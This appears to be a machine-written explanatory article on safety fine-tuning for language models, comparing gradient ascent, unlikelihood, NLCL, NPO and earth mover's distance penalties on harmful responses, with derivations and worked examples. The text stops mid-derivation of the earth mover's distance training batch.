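# Safety fine-tuning that penalises harmful outputs with distributional or contrastive losses

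## Supervised fine-tuning and what a safety penalty adds to it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on pairs of prompts and responses by raising the probability of each response. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Such a model will also follow harmful instructions unless something in its training counteracts this. One family of methods adds a safety penalty to the training loss, the number that training reduces. The penalty grows when the model's output stays close to an example of a harmful response. The methods differ mostly in how they measure closeness. Some use only the exact words of the harmful response, while others use a measure of meaning, such as the earth mover's distance between word distributions or a contrastive comparison with better text.

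### Tokens, distributions and embeddings

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the example of a model that, after "So long and thanks for", assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

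The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. (The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to an online textbook on training language models from human feedback, gives the formula.) This product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If every token of a 100-token response has probability 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A penalty on each token's probability can therefore behave quite differently from a penalty on the whole response's probability, even when both apply to the same text.

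Inside the model each token has a vector, a long list of numbers called its token embedding. Training sets these numbers, and tokens that writers use alike tend to end up with similar vectors. The idea behind this is the distributional hypothesis, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as the proposal that text alone, through the company words keep, can convey some aspects of meaning. The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

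$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

Words that are used in similar ways don't always mean the same thing. Opposites such as "safe" and "unsafe" appear in much the same sentences, so their vectors may well be close. Every loss that measures meaning through embeddings has this weakness.

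The model passes the embedding through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for the token using the surrounding text. These new vectors are the model's internal representations, or hidden states, and some safety penalties act on them instead of on the output.

### The SFT loss

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of predicting the next token across a vast body of text, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text. After the question "What is the capital of France?" it may go on to ask for the capital of Germany, as the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains, whereas a model that has gone through SFT replies that the capital is Paris. Both stages use the same loss, the negative log-likelihood. For a single prompt p and a response made of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$ it is

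$$\ell_\theta(p,y) = -\big[\log Q_\theta(y_1\mid p) + \log Q_\theta(y_2\mid p, y_1) + \dots + \log Q_\theta(y_T\mid p, y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})\big]$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and $Q_\theta$ for its next-token distribution. The SFT loss, written $\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta)$, is the average of this quantity over all the pairs in the data. In SFT the sum runs over the tokens of the response only, so the model gets no practice at predicting what users type.

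With the textbook's numbers, if the response in the data continues with "all", that token adds −log 0.44, or about 0.82, to the loss. If it continued with "that", the token would add −log 0.08, or about 2.53, and the resulting update would be larger. The loss at each position depends directly only on the probability of the token in the data, so for "all" it is 0.82 whether the remaining 0.56 of probability is on near-synonyms or on nonsense.

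The same blindness to meaning shows up in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence is zero when P and Q are the same, and swapping them usually changes its value. If P puts all its probability on the token in the data, the divergence equals −log Q of that token, which is what the token contributes to the SFT loss. SFT can therefore be seen as reducing the KL divergence between the data and the model's next-token distribution. Researchers also use KL divergence to keep a model close to an earlier copy of itself while they change something else about it.

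### Why ordinary instruction data leaves harmful requests open

Most of the relevant experiments start from Alpaca, a dataset and model that a Stanford group released in March 2023 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The group started with 175 human-written instructions and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate more in the same style, ending with 52,000 instructions and responses for under $500. Fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on this data produced a model that won 90 blind comparisons against text-davinci-003 and lost 89. The model also produced toxic text and fluent misinformation. The group wrote that it had not designed adequate safety measures, and it later took down the public demo, partly because the demo's content filters were inadequate.

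Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests even when the data contains no harmful material. The base model has already learned a great deal about crime, weapons and prejudice from pretraining. General instruction data then trains it on thousands of requests, nearly all followed by a compliant answer. The loss rewards that pattern, and if the data contains few refusals, almost nothing in the loss favours a different response to a harmful request. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) write in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that the better such a model follows instructions, the easier it becomes to get harmful content out of it. When they read an Alpaca-tuned LLaMA's responses to 50 malicious instructions, they judged 44 unsafe. They also noted that models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, accidentally picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals. This is consistent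 with the explanation that a model's tendency to refuse depends on whether its fine-tuning data contains refusals.

Another of their experiments suggests that the problem is compliance more than missing knowledge. They rephrased instructions to write hateful or inflammatory claims as questions beginning "Do you think that". Even the model trained without safety data gave mostly safe answers to the questions, but it still complied with the instructions. They tried only this one way of asking for an opinion, so the evidence is limited.

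Later work on models that already refuse harmful requests points the same way. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a single pass over Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, made three Llama and Qwen models substantially more harmful with no attack added. They then scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on StrongREJECT, an automated measure of harmfulness. In *DataShield* (2026), researchers scored such models' internal representations of harmful prompts for perceived harmfulness and for compliance, before and after harmless fine-tuning. Both scores rose, and harmful and harmless prompts stayed clearly separable. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had preserved the distinction but made the models more inclined to comply. The parallel is only suggestive, because the models in both studies had already had safety training, while a base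 model fine-tuned on Alpaca has had none.

### The usual remedy: write safe responses

The obvious fix for data that lacks refusals is to add some. Bianchi and colleagues did this in 2023, when open instruction-following models were new, and their method is still the natural baseline. They randomly sampled 2,000 questions from a set that Anthropic had collected from people trying to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, wrote a safe response to each, usually a refusal, and the researchers reviewed the responses by hand. They also had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite the questions as instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. The rewriting mattered because models trained only on the question versions complied more often with harmful instructions.

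They then added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 pairs from a cleaned version of Alpaca and ran SFT for four epochs on LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. The loss function stayed the same, so SFT raised the probability of refusals in the same way as that of any other response in the data. A few hundred safe examples made the models markedly less harmful, but large numbers of them also made the models refuse harmless requests.

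To save computation, Bianchi and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which most experiments in this field also use. LoRA freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to a chosen weight matrix. At rank 4, the setting they used, LoRA trains 32,768 parameters for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix instead of about 16.8 million.

The safe responses are the expensive part. People can write them, but this is slow and costs money. Another model can also write them, but only if a capable and safe model already exists and its owner permits the use. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) object in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* that relying on an existing safe model somewhat defeats the purpose of making one. The other standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually comes after SFT. In its common form,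 it needs people to compare several responses to the same prompt, and Lu and colleagues list the cost of these comparisons first among their motives in their ICLR 2025 poster.

### Harmful responses come cheap

An unsafe model can generate the harmful responses needed for training. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca, then had it answer harmful prompts from existing collections. They ran the answers through OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier that flags harmful text, and kept 1,000 of the flagged ones. This process didn't require anyone to write refusals. They considered reusing the rejected responses in RLHF datasets but decided against it, because a response that people liked less than another may still be safe.

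The procedure still relies on someone else's model, the moderation service, and any kind of harm that service misses will also be missing from the examples. However, flagging a bad answer is easier than writing a good one.

Replacing safe responses with harmful ones loses information, because a harmful response rules out an output without showing the model what to say instead. The remaining possibilities include refusals, useful warnings and gibberish, so something else has to keep the output sensible. Plain SFT on harmful responses would raise their probability, so these examples need a loss that lowers it.

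### The general form

Methods of this kind minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{penalty}(\theta)$$

where the SFT loss runs over ordinary prompts and responses and the safety penalty over the harmful examples. The penalty weight λ is a number that the researcher chooses. At zero the formula is ordinary SFT. As λ grows, moving away from the harmful examples counts for more and fitting the ordinary data counts for less. The ordinary data does the job of keeping the output sensible: it holds the model to fluent, relevant answers while the penalty steers it off the harmful ones. Lu and colleagues call SFT with a penalty on harmful responses toxicity-avoiding supervised fine-tuning (TA-SFT).

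Lu and colleagues mix ordinary and harmful examples and draw each training batch at random, applying the SFT loss to the ordinary examples and the penalty to the harmful ones. If a batch contains none of one kind, the corresponding term is zero. With 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful ones, a batch of 96 contains between four and five harmful examples on average. With only 100 harmful ones, the average falls to about half an example, so most batches carry no penalty. This is one reason the right λ depends on the amount of harmful data. It also depends on the units of the penalty, so λ values from different methods can't be compared directly.

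Safety penalties differ in three ways. One is the choice of examples. Some methods use only harmful responses. Others pair each harmful response with a better response to the same prompt, which brings back some of the work of writing safe text but trains the model toward the better response as well as away from the harmful one.

Penalties also differ in how they measure distance. The simplest ones lower the probability of the exact harmful response and ignore meaning, so they treat a synonym of a harmful word like any other word. The earth mover's distance measures how much probability must move between tokens and how far, and it can use the similarity of the tokens' embeddings to determine how far. Contrastive losses compare how close the model is to a harmful example with how close it is to a good one.

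The last is whether the method measures distance on each token's next-token distribution, over the whole response, or on the internal representations. Two methods can share the same examples and general idea but still differ here, with large effects on what the penalty can change.

The tests often report attack success rate and over-refusal. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests, usually ones that an attacker has disguised or optimised, that draw a harmful answer. It depends on the set of requests and on who or what judges the answers, so rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Lu and colleagues give the example "How to kill a Python process?", a routine programming question. A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero, so a low ASR means little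 without the same model's over-refusal rate.

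## Lowering the probability of harmful responses

The simplest safety penalty is the SFT loss with its sign reversed. SFT changes a model's weights by gradient descent: each step moves them slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. On harmful text, a developer can do the opposite, so that each step makes the harmful response less likely. Researchers call this gradient ascent, because it climbs the SFT loss. Written as a penalty to minimise over N harmful pairs of prompt and response, it is

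$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log Q_\theta(y_i\mid p_i)$$

This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Another training step can therefore always lower the loss, however unlikely the response has become.

The size of the steps makes matters worse. Just before it produces a next-token distribution, the model computes a score $z_k$ (also called a logit) for every token k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

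$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

One step of gradient ascent to penalise a token y changes its score by $-(1-q_y)$ and the score of every other token k by $+q_k$, both multiplied by the step size, where q is the probability the model assigns to each token. Before this multiplication, the change is only −0.01 for a penalised token with probability 0.99, but −0.99 for one with probability 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore has the least effect on the scores of the tokens the model is most likely to produce, and continues to lower the scores of tokens it has almost stopped producing by nearly the maximum amount.

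In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning, which means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. When they used gradient ascent alone, the model underwent what they call catastrophic collapse. It soon wrote gibberish, and its scores on other tasks quickly dropped to zero. Unlearning improved only briefly before it deteriorated too.

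### Harmful-response unlearning in 2023

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) was among the first papers to use gradient ascent on a language model's harmful responses. The harmful questions and answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety dataset, and the ordinary questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. The models were OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B.

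Gradient ascent alone made the model write nonsense in reply to ordinary questions as well as harmful ones. An SFT loss on ordinary data didn't protect ordinary answers well, so a KL divergence term was used to hold the model close to its original next-token distributions on ordinary prompts. The experiments also included a "random mismatch" term, which applied the SFT loss to harmful prompts paired with unrelated, harmless answers. The format of the ordinary data mattered too, because if the harmful examples were questions and answers but the ordinary data was, say, book text, the model could learn to decide what to write from the format alone.

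For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on BookCorpus, a collection of books, with no penalty. They then gave each model 200 harmful prompts that it had not met in training, and a moderation model flagged the harmful answers:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on books | Gradient ascent with KL term | The same with random mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53% | 34.5% | 3% | 7% |
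| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 16% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5% | 52.5% | 1% | 3% |

The effect clearly carried over to new prompts. But the models' answers were mostly whitespace or nonsense, so the low rates don't mean that they had learned to refuse. For OPT-1.3B, distinct tokens made up about 80% of an answer before gradient ascent and about 10% after it. In the books column, OPT-2.7B's harmful rate fell by more than two thirds after training that had nothing to do with safety, which is a reason to be cautious about the measure itself.

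Yao and colleagues acknowledged this. They argued that nonsense is the best one can expect when the data contains no good answers, and that a developer with few resources should prioritise stopping harmful output. Their evidence that ordinary answers kept their quality is weaker than their evidence on harm. A reward model, which scores the quality of answers, rated Llama 2's ordinary answers at −3.34 before training, −4.25 after gradient ascent and −3.44 with random mismatch added. The test questions also came from TruthfulQA, the dataset on which the KL term had kept the model's outputs close to the original's, so the scores show little about other tasks.

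They observed that after about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful examples had risen past 60, yet the model still gave harmful answers. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, by which time it was writing whitespace. This matters for every method in this section, because a large fall in the probability of particular harmful texts had left the model able to write others.

### Unlikelihood training

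A penalty with a lowest value removes one cause of the collapse. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed one for a different problem, repetition. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the word sequences that they checked were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their unlikelihood loss for an unwanted token y is

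$$\mathcal{L}_{UL} = -\log(1-q_y)$$

Welleck and colleagues' unlikelihood loss is zero when an unwanted token has no probability and grows as the token becomes more likely. The unwanted tokens had already appeared in the text. Safety was not the aim, but they mention a related method, negative training, which He and Glass used in 2019 against malicious responses in dialogue.

One descent step on this loss changes the score of y by $-q_y$, so the decrease shrinks as the token becomes less likely. The change is −0.99 for a token with probability 0.99 and −0.01 for a token with probability 0.01, whereas gradient ascent lowers the score more when the token is less likely.

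Welleck and colleagues originally applied the unlikelihood loss alongside the ordinary likelihood loss at the same position, so one term lowered the probability of repeated tokens while the other raised the probability of the correct token. When TA-SFT penalises a harmful response, there is no correct token to raise, so only the penalty acts at that position. The ordinary data keeps the model fluent elsewhere.

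### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the penalised token loses, the others gain. The loss changes with $q_y$ at the rate $1/(1-q_y)$. Under the softmax, $q_y$ changes with its own score at the rate $q_y(1-q_y)$ and with the score of another token k at the rate $-q_y q_k$. Multiplying these together and reversing the sign, because descent goes downhill, gives the step on each score:

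$$\Delta z_y = -q_y, \qquad \Delta z_k = +\frac{q_y\,q_k}{1-q_y}$$

Every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a model is about to answer a harmful request and has only four tokens to choose from. The penalty falls on "Sure" because it is the first token of the harmful response in the data. The numbers are illustrative, and the step size is 1.

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after one step |
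|---|---|---|---|
| Sure (penalised) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.36 |
| Certainly | 0.30 | +0.45 | 0.52 |
| Sorry | 0.08 | +0.12 | 0.10 |
| The | 0.02 | +0.03 | 0.02 |

The step lowers the probability of "Sure" by 0.24, but about nine tenths of that moves to "Certainly". Both tokens open a compliant answer, and their combined probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. The penalty has lowered the probability of "Sure" nearly as far as it can, but has barely changed how likely the model is to comply.

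The step raises the scores of other tokens in proportion to their probability. Synonyms of "Sure" gain most here because a token that fits in the same place usually has a high probability already. If the model had been likely to refuse, "Sorry" would have gained most instead.

The example changes each score separately, whereas real training changes weights that all the tokens share. "Sure" and "Certainly" probably have similar vectors, so a change that lowers one score may also lower the other, and the synonym would then gain less than the table shows. If other harmful examples in the training data begin with "Certainly", the penalty applies to that token too. A likelihood penalty can therefore cover many wordings, but it needs examples of them.

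Gradient ascent divides the gains in the same proportions, and it also handles unlikely tokens badly. If the penalised token among the same four is "The", at 0.02, a gradient-ascent step of size 1 raises "Sure" from 0.60 to 0.69 and lowers "Certainly" from 0.30 to 0.25 and "Sorry" from 0.08 to 0.05. "The" can lose at most 0.02, so most of what "Sure" gains comes from tokens that no example had penalised. An unlikelihood step on "The" would barely change the probabilities, because the step's size shrinks with the token's probability.

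*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It proves that after a gradient-ascent step the most probable of the other outputs always gains probability, and it finds that the effect is stronger when the penalised output is already unlikely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole responses. The source of the harmful text therefore matters for a safety penalty. Text written by the model itself, as in TA-SFT, consists mostly of tokens that are likely under the model, while text from elsewhere, such as the PKU-SafeRLHF answers, may contain many unlikely ones. Gradient ascent eventually makes even the model's own text unlikely, and each further step then mainly raises the probability of outputs that the model was already most likely to produce.

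### NLCL, from the ORPO odds ratio

Lu and colleagues built a likelihood penalty, the negative log of complementary likelihood (NLCL), to compare with the earth mover's distance. They took it from a loss for paired responses. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, had noticed that SFT on good responses can also make bad ones more likely. When they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, only on the responses that people had preferred in a dataset of comparisons, the log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the preferred ones. A plausible reason is that both kinds are dialogue in the same style, and SFT has no term that lowers the probability of the rejected ones.

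Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a loss term that compares the odds of the preferred and rejected responses. A response with probability Q has odds of Q/(1 − Q), so a probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3.

With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the added term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{OR} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid p)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid p)}\right), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

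The loss term shrinks as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Hong and colleagues add this term to the SFT loss on the preferred response with a small weight, between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models.

Lu and colleagues have no preferred response, so they set its odds to 1. The ratio becomes $1/\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid p)$, the loss becomes $\log(1+\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid p))$, and because $1+\text{odds}$ equals $1/(1-Q_\theta)$, what remains for each harmful pair is

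$$\mathcal{L}_{NLCL} = -\log\big(1-Q_\theta(y\mid p)\big)$$

This is the unlikelihood loss applied to a whole response instead of a single token, and its minimum is also zero. The two losses are identical when the response is one token long.

For longer responses, everything depends on what $Q_\theta(y\mid p)$ stands for. An NLCL step equals a gradient-ascent step multiplied by the odds of the harmful response. If $Q_\theta$ is the probability of the whole response, then for 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each it is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and so are the odds. Computers that store numbers in the usual 32-bit format would round the loss to exactly zero, and the penalty would do nothing. Hong and colleagues avoid this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens:

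$$\log Q_\theta(y\mid p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log Q_\theta(y_t\mid p, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The same response then has a $Q_\theta$ of 0.5, odds of 1 and an NLCL of 0.69, which is a usable training signal.

Lu and colleagues' printed formula for NLCL uses the probability of the whole response, and they mention no averaging. Taken literally, this loss could hardly have trained their models, and even their largest penalty weight, 55, does not come close to making up for 30 orders of magnitude. Yet NLCL made the models much less harmful in their tests. They also write that they follow ORPO, and they call the penalty "ORPO loss" at one point in the appendix. They most likely used ORPO's length-averaged probability, and anyone who reproduces the work from the printed formula should check this first.

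Averaging also changes which tokens the penalty acts on. If a harmful response has three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.60 and 0.10, unlikelihood training changes their scores by −0.99, −0.60 and −0.10. The largest change is to the most predictable token, which in fluent text is often the second half of a word or a bit of grammar that is just as necessary in harmless text. Length-averaged NLCL changes the scores by about −0.002, −0.09 and −0.19, so it barely affects the most predictable token and acts most on the least predictable one. Gradient ascent also acts most on the least predictable token, but NLCL's weight falls as the whole response becomes less likely.

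Neither version takes the meaning of tokens into account. Lu and colleagues write that NLCL treats all tokens outside the harmful response as equally important. The four-token example suggests that the problem is somewhat worse, because the softmax doesn't distribute the gains in probability equally, and a likely synonym gains more than less likely tokens.

### Negative preference optimisation

NLCL's weight depends on how probable the harmful response is now. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed for unlearning, compares that probability with what it was before training. They began with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss for pairs of better and worse responses, and dropped the better response. With $Q_{ref}$ for a frozen copy of the starting model, the loss for one unwanted response is

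$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{Q_\theta(y\mid p)}{Q_{ref}(y\mid p)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where β is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The lowest value is again zero. An NPO step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,Q_\theta^{\beta}}{Q_\theta^{\beta}+Q_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

All four penalties can be put in this form, which makes their differences easy to see:

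| Penalty | Lowest value | Weight on the gradient-ascent step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | none | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | 0 | $q_y/(1-q_y)$, separately for each token |
| NLCL | 0 | $Q_\theta/(1-Q_\theta)$ |
| NPO | 0 | $2Q_\theta^{\beta}/(Q_\theta^{\beta}+Q_{ref}^{\beta})$ |

At the start of training, $Q_\theta$ equals $Q_{ref}$, so W is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. Because NPO uses the ratio of these two probabilities, the signal is at full strength from the first step, even when the response is long and its probability is tiny. As the response becomes less likely than it was under $Q_{ref}$, W falls towards zero and the updates weaken.

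β determines how soon that happens. If the probability of each token in a 100-token response falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the probability of the whole response falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its starting value. With β at 1, W is then about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the penalty has effectively no influence, whereas with β at 0.1, W is about 0.19 and training continues. As β approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

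Zhang and colleagues proved how much this slows the collapse in a simple case, a logistic-regression classifier with nearly unrelated training examples. The distance between the weights and their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The weights still drift without limit under NPO, but multiplying the steps by ten adds only a roughly fixed distance.

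For language models, the evidence comes from experiments in making Llama 2 7B Chat forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each author. An attempt counted as a success if a statistical test could not distinguish the model's behaviour on the forgotten authors from that of a model trained without them. On the 1% task, gradient ascent was at its best after six steps and then quickly got worse, so a developer would have to stop at the right moment, which varied from case to case. On the 5% task, only NPO and its variants succeeded. On the 10% task, NPO with an added SFT loss on the data to be kept was the only method that succeeded and still left most of the model's other abilities intact.

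That added loss plays the same role as $\mathcal{L}_{SFT}$ in TA-SFT. It protected ordinary answers and, up to a point, also improved forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2, the model resembled the retrained one more closely, but at 5 forgetting got worse again. They suggest that the SFT loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts.

It is unclear how far this carries over to safety. Forgetting an invented author's birthplace is a much narrower task than no longer helping with harmful requests, and Zhang and colleagues leave tests with adversarial prompts to future work. The weight W also changes only the size of each step. At each position in the text, NPO moves the tokens' scores in the same direction as gradient ascent, so the score of a likely synonym still rises most.

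### What training on negative examples alone teaches

A model trained with one of these penalties still has to give some answer, even if its training data contains no good ones. In the 2026 version of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues examined whether training moves a model steadily towards particular answers or just away from the bad ones, without a consistent direction. They recorded a fully trained model's answers to prompts that it had not trained on. Then, for each of several earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), they calculated whether the next update would make those final answers more or less likely. Their score is the inner product of the gradient of the training loss and the gradient of the SFT loss on the final answers, and it is positive when the update makes those answers more likely.

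Wang and colleagues ran NPO for 70 steps on TOFU's 5% task with Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The scores were positive at every checkpoint, so penalising unwanted answers had consistently shifted the models towards certain other answers, even though no example specified them. They call this target shaping. It is consistent with the squeezing argument, in which probability moves to answers that were already likely.

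A stable target is not necessarily a good one. In the TOFU experiments of Zhang and colleagues, NPO with the added SFT loss produced fluent sentences in the same form as the true answers but with the wrong facts, which counts as success in unlearning. For a harmful request, the counterpart could be a refusal, an evasion or the same help in other words, and a likelihood penalty has no term that favours one over another. Which one the model moves towards depends on how likely each was before the penalty was applied, and a base model fine-tuned on Alpaca tends to comply.

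The finding may not hold when negative examples are only part of the training. Wang and colleagues also probed methods that raise good responses and lower bad ones at the same time. In DPO, for prompts from a related but different dataset, the negative part at first pushed against the final answers and only later helped to shape them. For prompts like those in training, it did not clearly shape the answers at any stage. In two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, the negative part worked against the final answers throughout. TA-SFT also mixes the two, but they did not probe it.

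## The earth mover's distance penalty step by step

Likelihood penalties depend only on how probable the recorded harmful text is, so switching to a synonym reduces them as much as switching to a refusal. The earth mover's distance (EMD) distinguishes these two cases. It is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where moving probability between dissimilar tokens takes more work than moving it between similar ones. The name comes from the image of rearranging piles of earth with as little work as possible.

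### Moving probability at the least cost

Take two next-token distributions, P and Q, over the same vocabulary V. A coupling γ is a complete plan for turning P into Q: γ(x, y) is the amount of probability that moves from token x to token y. Let d(x, y) be the cost of moving one unit of probability from x to y. The distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

$$\text{EMD}(P,Q)=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{x,y\in V}d(x,y)\,\gamma(x,y)$$

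Every plan must meet these constraints:

$$\sum_{y}\gamma(x,y)=P(x),\qquad \sum_{x}\gamma(x,y)=Q(y),\qquad \gamma(x,y)\ge 0$$

The constraints require that all the probability P has at x either moves elsewhere or stays at x at no cost, and that exactly Q(y) ends up at y. Minimising the total cost is a linear programme because the cost and the constraints are linear in γ. The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) calls it the Kantorovich problem and extends it to continuous distributions, where it has infinitely many unknowns. For a language model, γ is a finite table with one row and one column per token.

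The choice of d brings in meaning. Lu and colleagues use cosine distance. They scale each token embedding to length 1, written ê, and set

$$d(x,y)=1-\cos(\hat e_x,\hat e_y)=\tfrac12\,\|\hat e_x-\hat e_y\|^2$$

The cost is 0 for identical directions, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that "Sure" and "Certainly" from the likelihood example have a cosine of 0.9, and that each has a cosine of 0.2 with "Sorry". The distance between two tokens is one minus their cosine. Let P be half "Sure" and half "Sorry", and let Q be 0.7 "Certainly" and 0.3 "Sorry". The optimal plan leaves 0.3 on "Sorry", moves 0.5 from "Sure" to "Certainly" over a distance of 0.1, and moves the remaining 0.2 from "Sorry" to "Certainly" over a distance of 0.8. The earth mover's distance is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.21.

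If Q had 0.7 on "The" instead of "Certainly", the distance would be 0.63, three times as large. The KL divergence from P to Q is infinite in both cases because Q gives no probability to "Sure", so it does not distinguish a near-synonym from an unrelated word.

*From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner, Sun and colleagues, 2015) had already combined the earth mover's distance with word embeddings to compare documents. Its Word Mover's Distance is the least total distance that the words of one document must travel in embedding space to become the words of another, so two documents with no words in common can still be close. A language model produces a distribution over words at every position, so the same calculation can serve as a training loss.

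### EMO: the same distance, minimised

Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *EMO*, used the distance to train language models on ordinary text. They wanted a loss that penalises near-synonyms less than unrelated words. If the next word in the text is "glad", a model that predicts "happy" should get a smaller penalty than one that predicts "galaxy".

Computing the distance exactly was impractical for Ren and colleagues. Standard solvers need a number of operations that grows as $|V|^3\log|V|$, which is over 10¹⁴ at every position in the text for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size used by the first Llama models. External solvers also break the chain of derivatives that gradient descent needs. Ren and colleagues therefore chose the plan γ(x, y) = Q(x)P(y), which spreads each token's probability across the vocabulary in the proportions given by P. This plan satisfies the constraints but may not have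 the lowest cost, so its cost is an upper bound on the distance. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example above, the bound is 0.435 and the true distance is 0.21. Lowering an upper bound is a sound way to lower the distance, and this bound is simple to differentiate.

The researchers took the embeddings from the pretrained model's output layer and kept them fixed. They argue that this layer is suitable because pretraining pulls a token's output vector towards the model's representation of every context in which that token comes next, so tokens that fit the same contexts end up close together. They then added the earth mover's distance term to the ordinary loss.

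Ren and colleagues tested the method on two small models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, and it beat the ordinary loss on all six text collections they tried. On WikiText-2, for example, it raised GPT-2's score on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, from 77.5 to 87.5. They also fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on Wikipedia text and tested it on other tasks. Its accuracy at recognising emotion in tweets was 65.6% with their loss and 53.5% with the ordinary one, though the two were nearly level on several other tasks. In a test with text from a larger GPT-2 model, their method was slightly worse at predicting the exact next token, as theory would suggest. Its perplexity (a measure of surprise, where lower is better) was 74.9, against 70.1 with the ordinary loss. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the probability that their model gives to plausible alternatives.

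These results support the view that similarity between embeddings is a useful signal for training a model towards good text. They don't show whether it is also useful in TA-SFT, which flips the sign to increase the distance from harmful text. Maximising the distance from a recorded token doesn't give the model a single target, as minimising it does, because any output far enough away will do.

### One training batch

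A TA-SFT batch of 96 prompt-response pairs mixes ordinary pairs, which get the SFT loss, with harmful pairs, which get the penalty. For both kinds of pair, the model takes the prompt and the recorded response as input and computes a next-token distribution at every position of the response. The distribution at position t is conditioned on the prompt and the first t − 1 tokens of the recorded response, rather than on tokens the model generated.

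For a harmful pair, the penalty needs a distribution P over the harmful response's next token at each position. The true distribution is unknown because the data contains only one response per prompt, so Lu and colleagues follow EMO and use a one-hot distribution, which gives probability 1 to the recorded token and 0 to every other token.

The training program then computes the model's mean embedding at that position. Each token's unit embedding counts in proportion to its probability:

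$$\mu_t=\sum_{w\in V}Q_\theta(w\mid p,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\,\hat e_w$$

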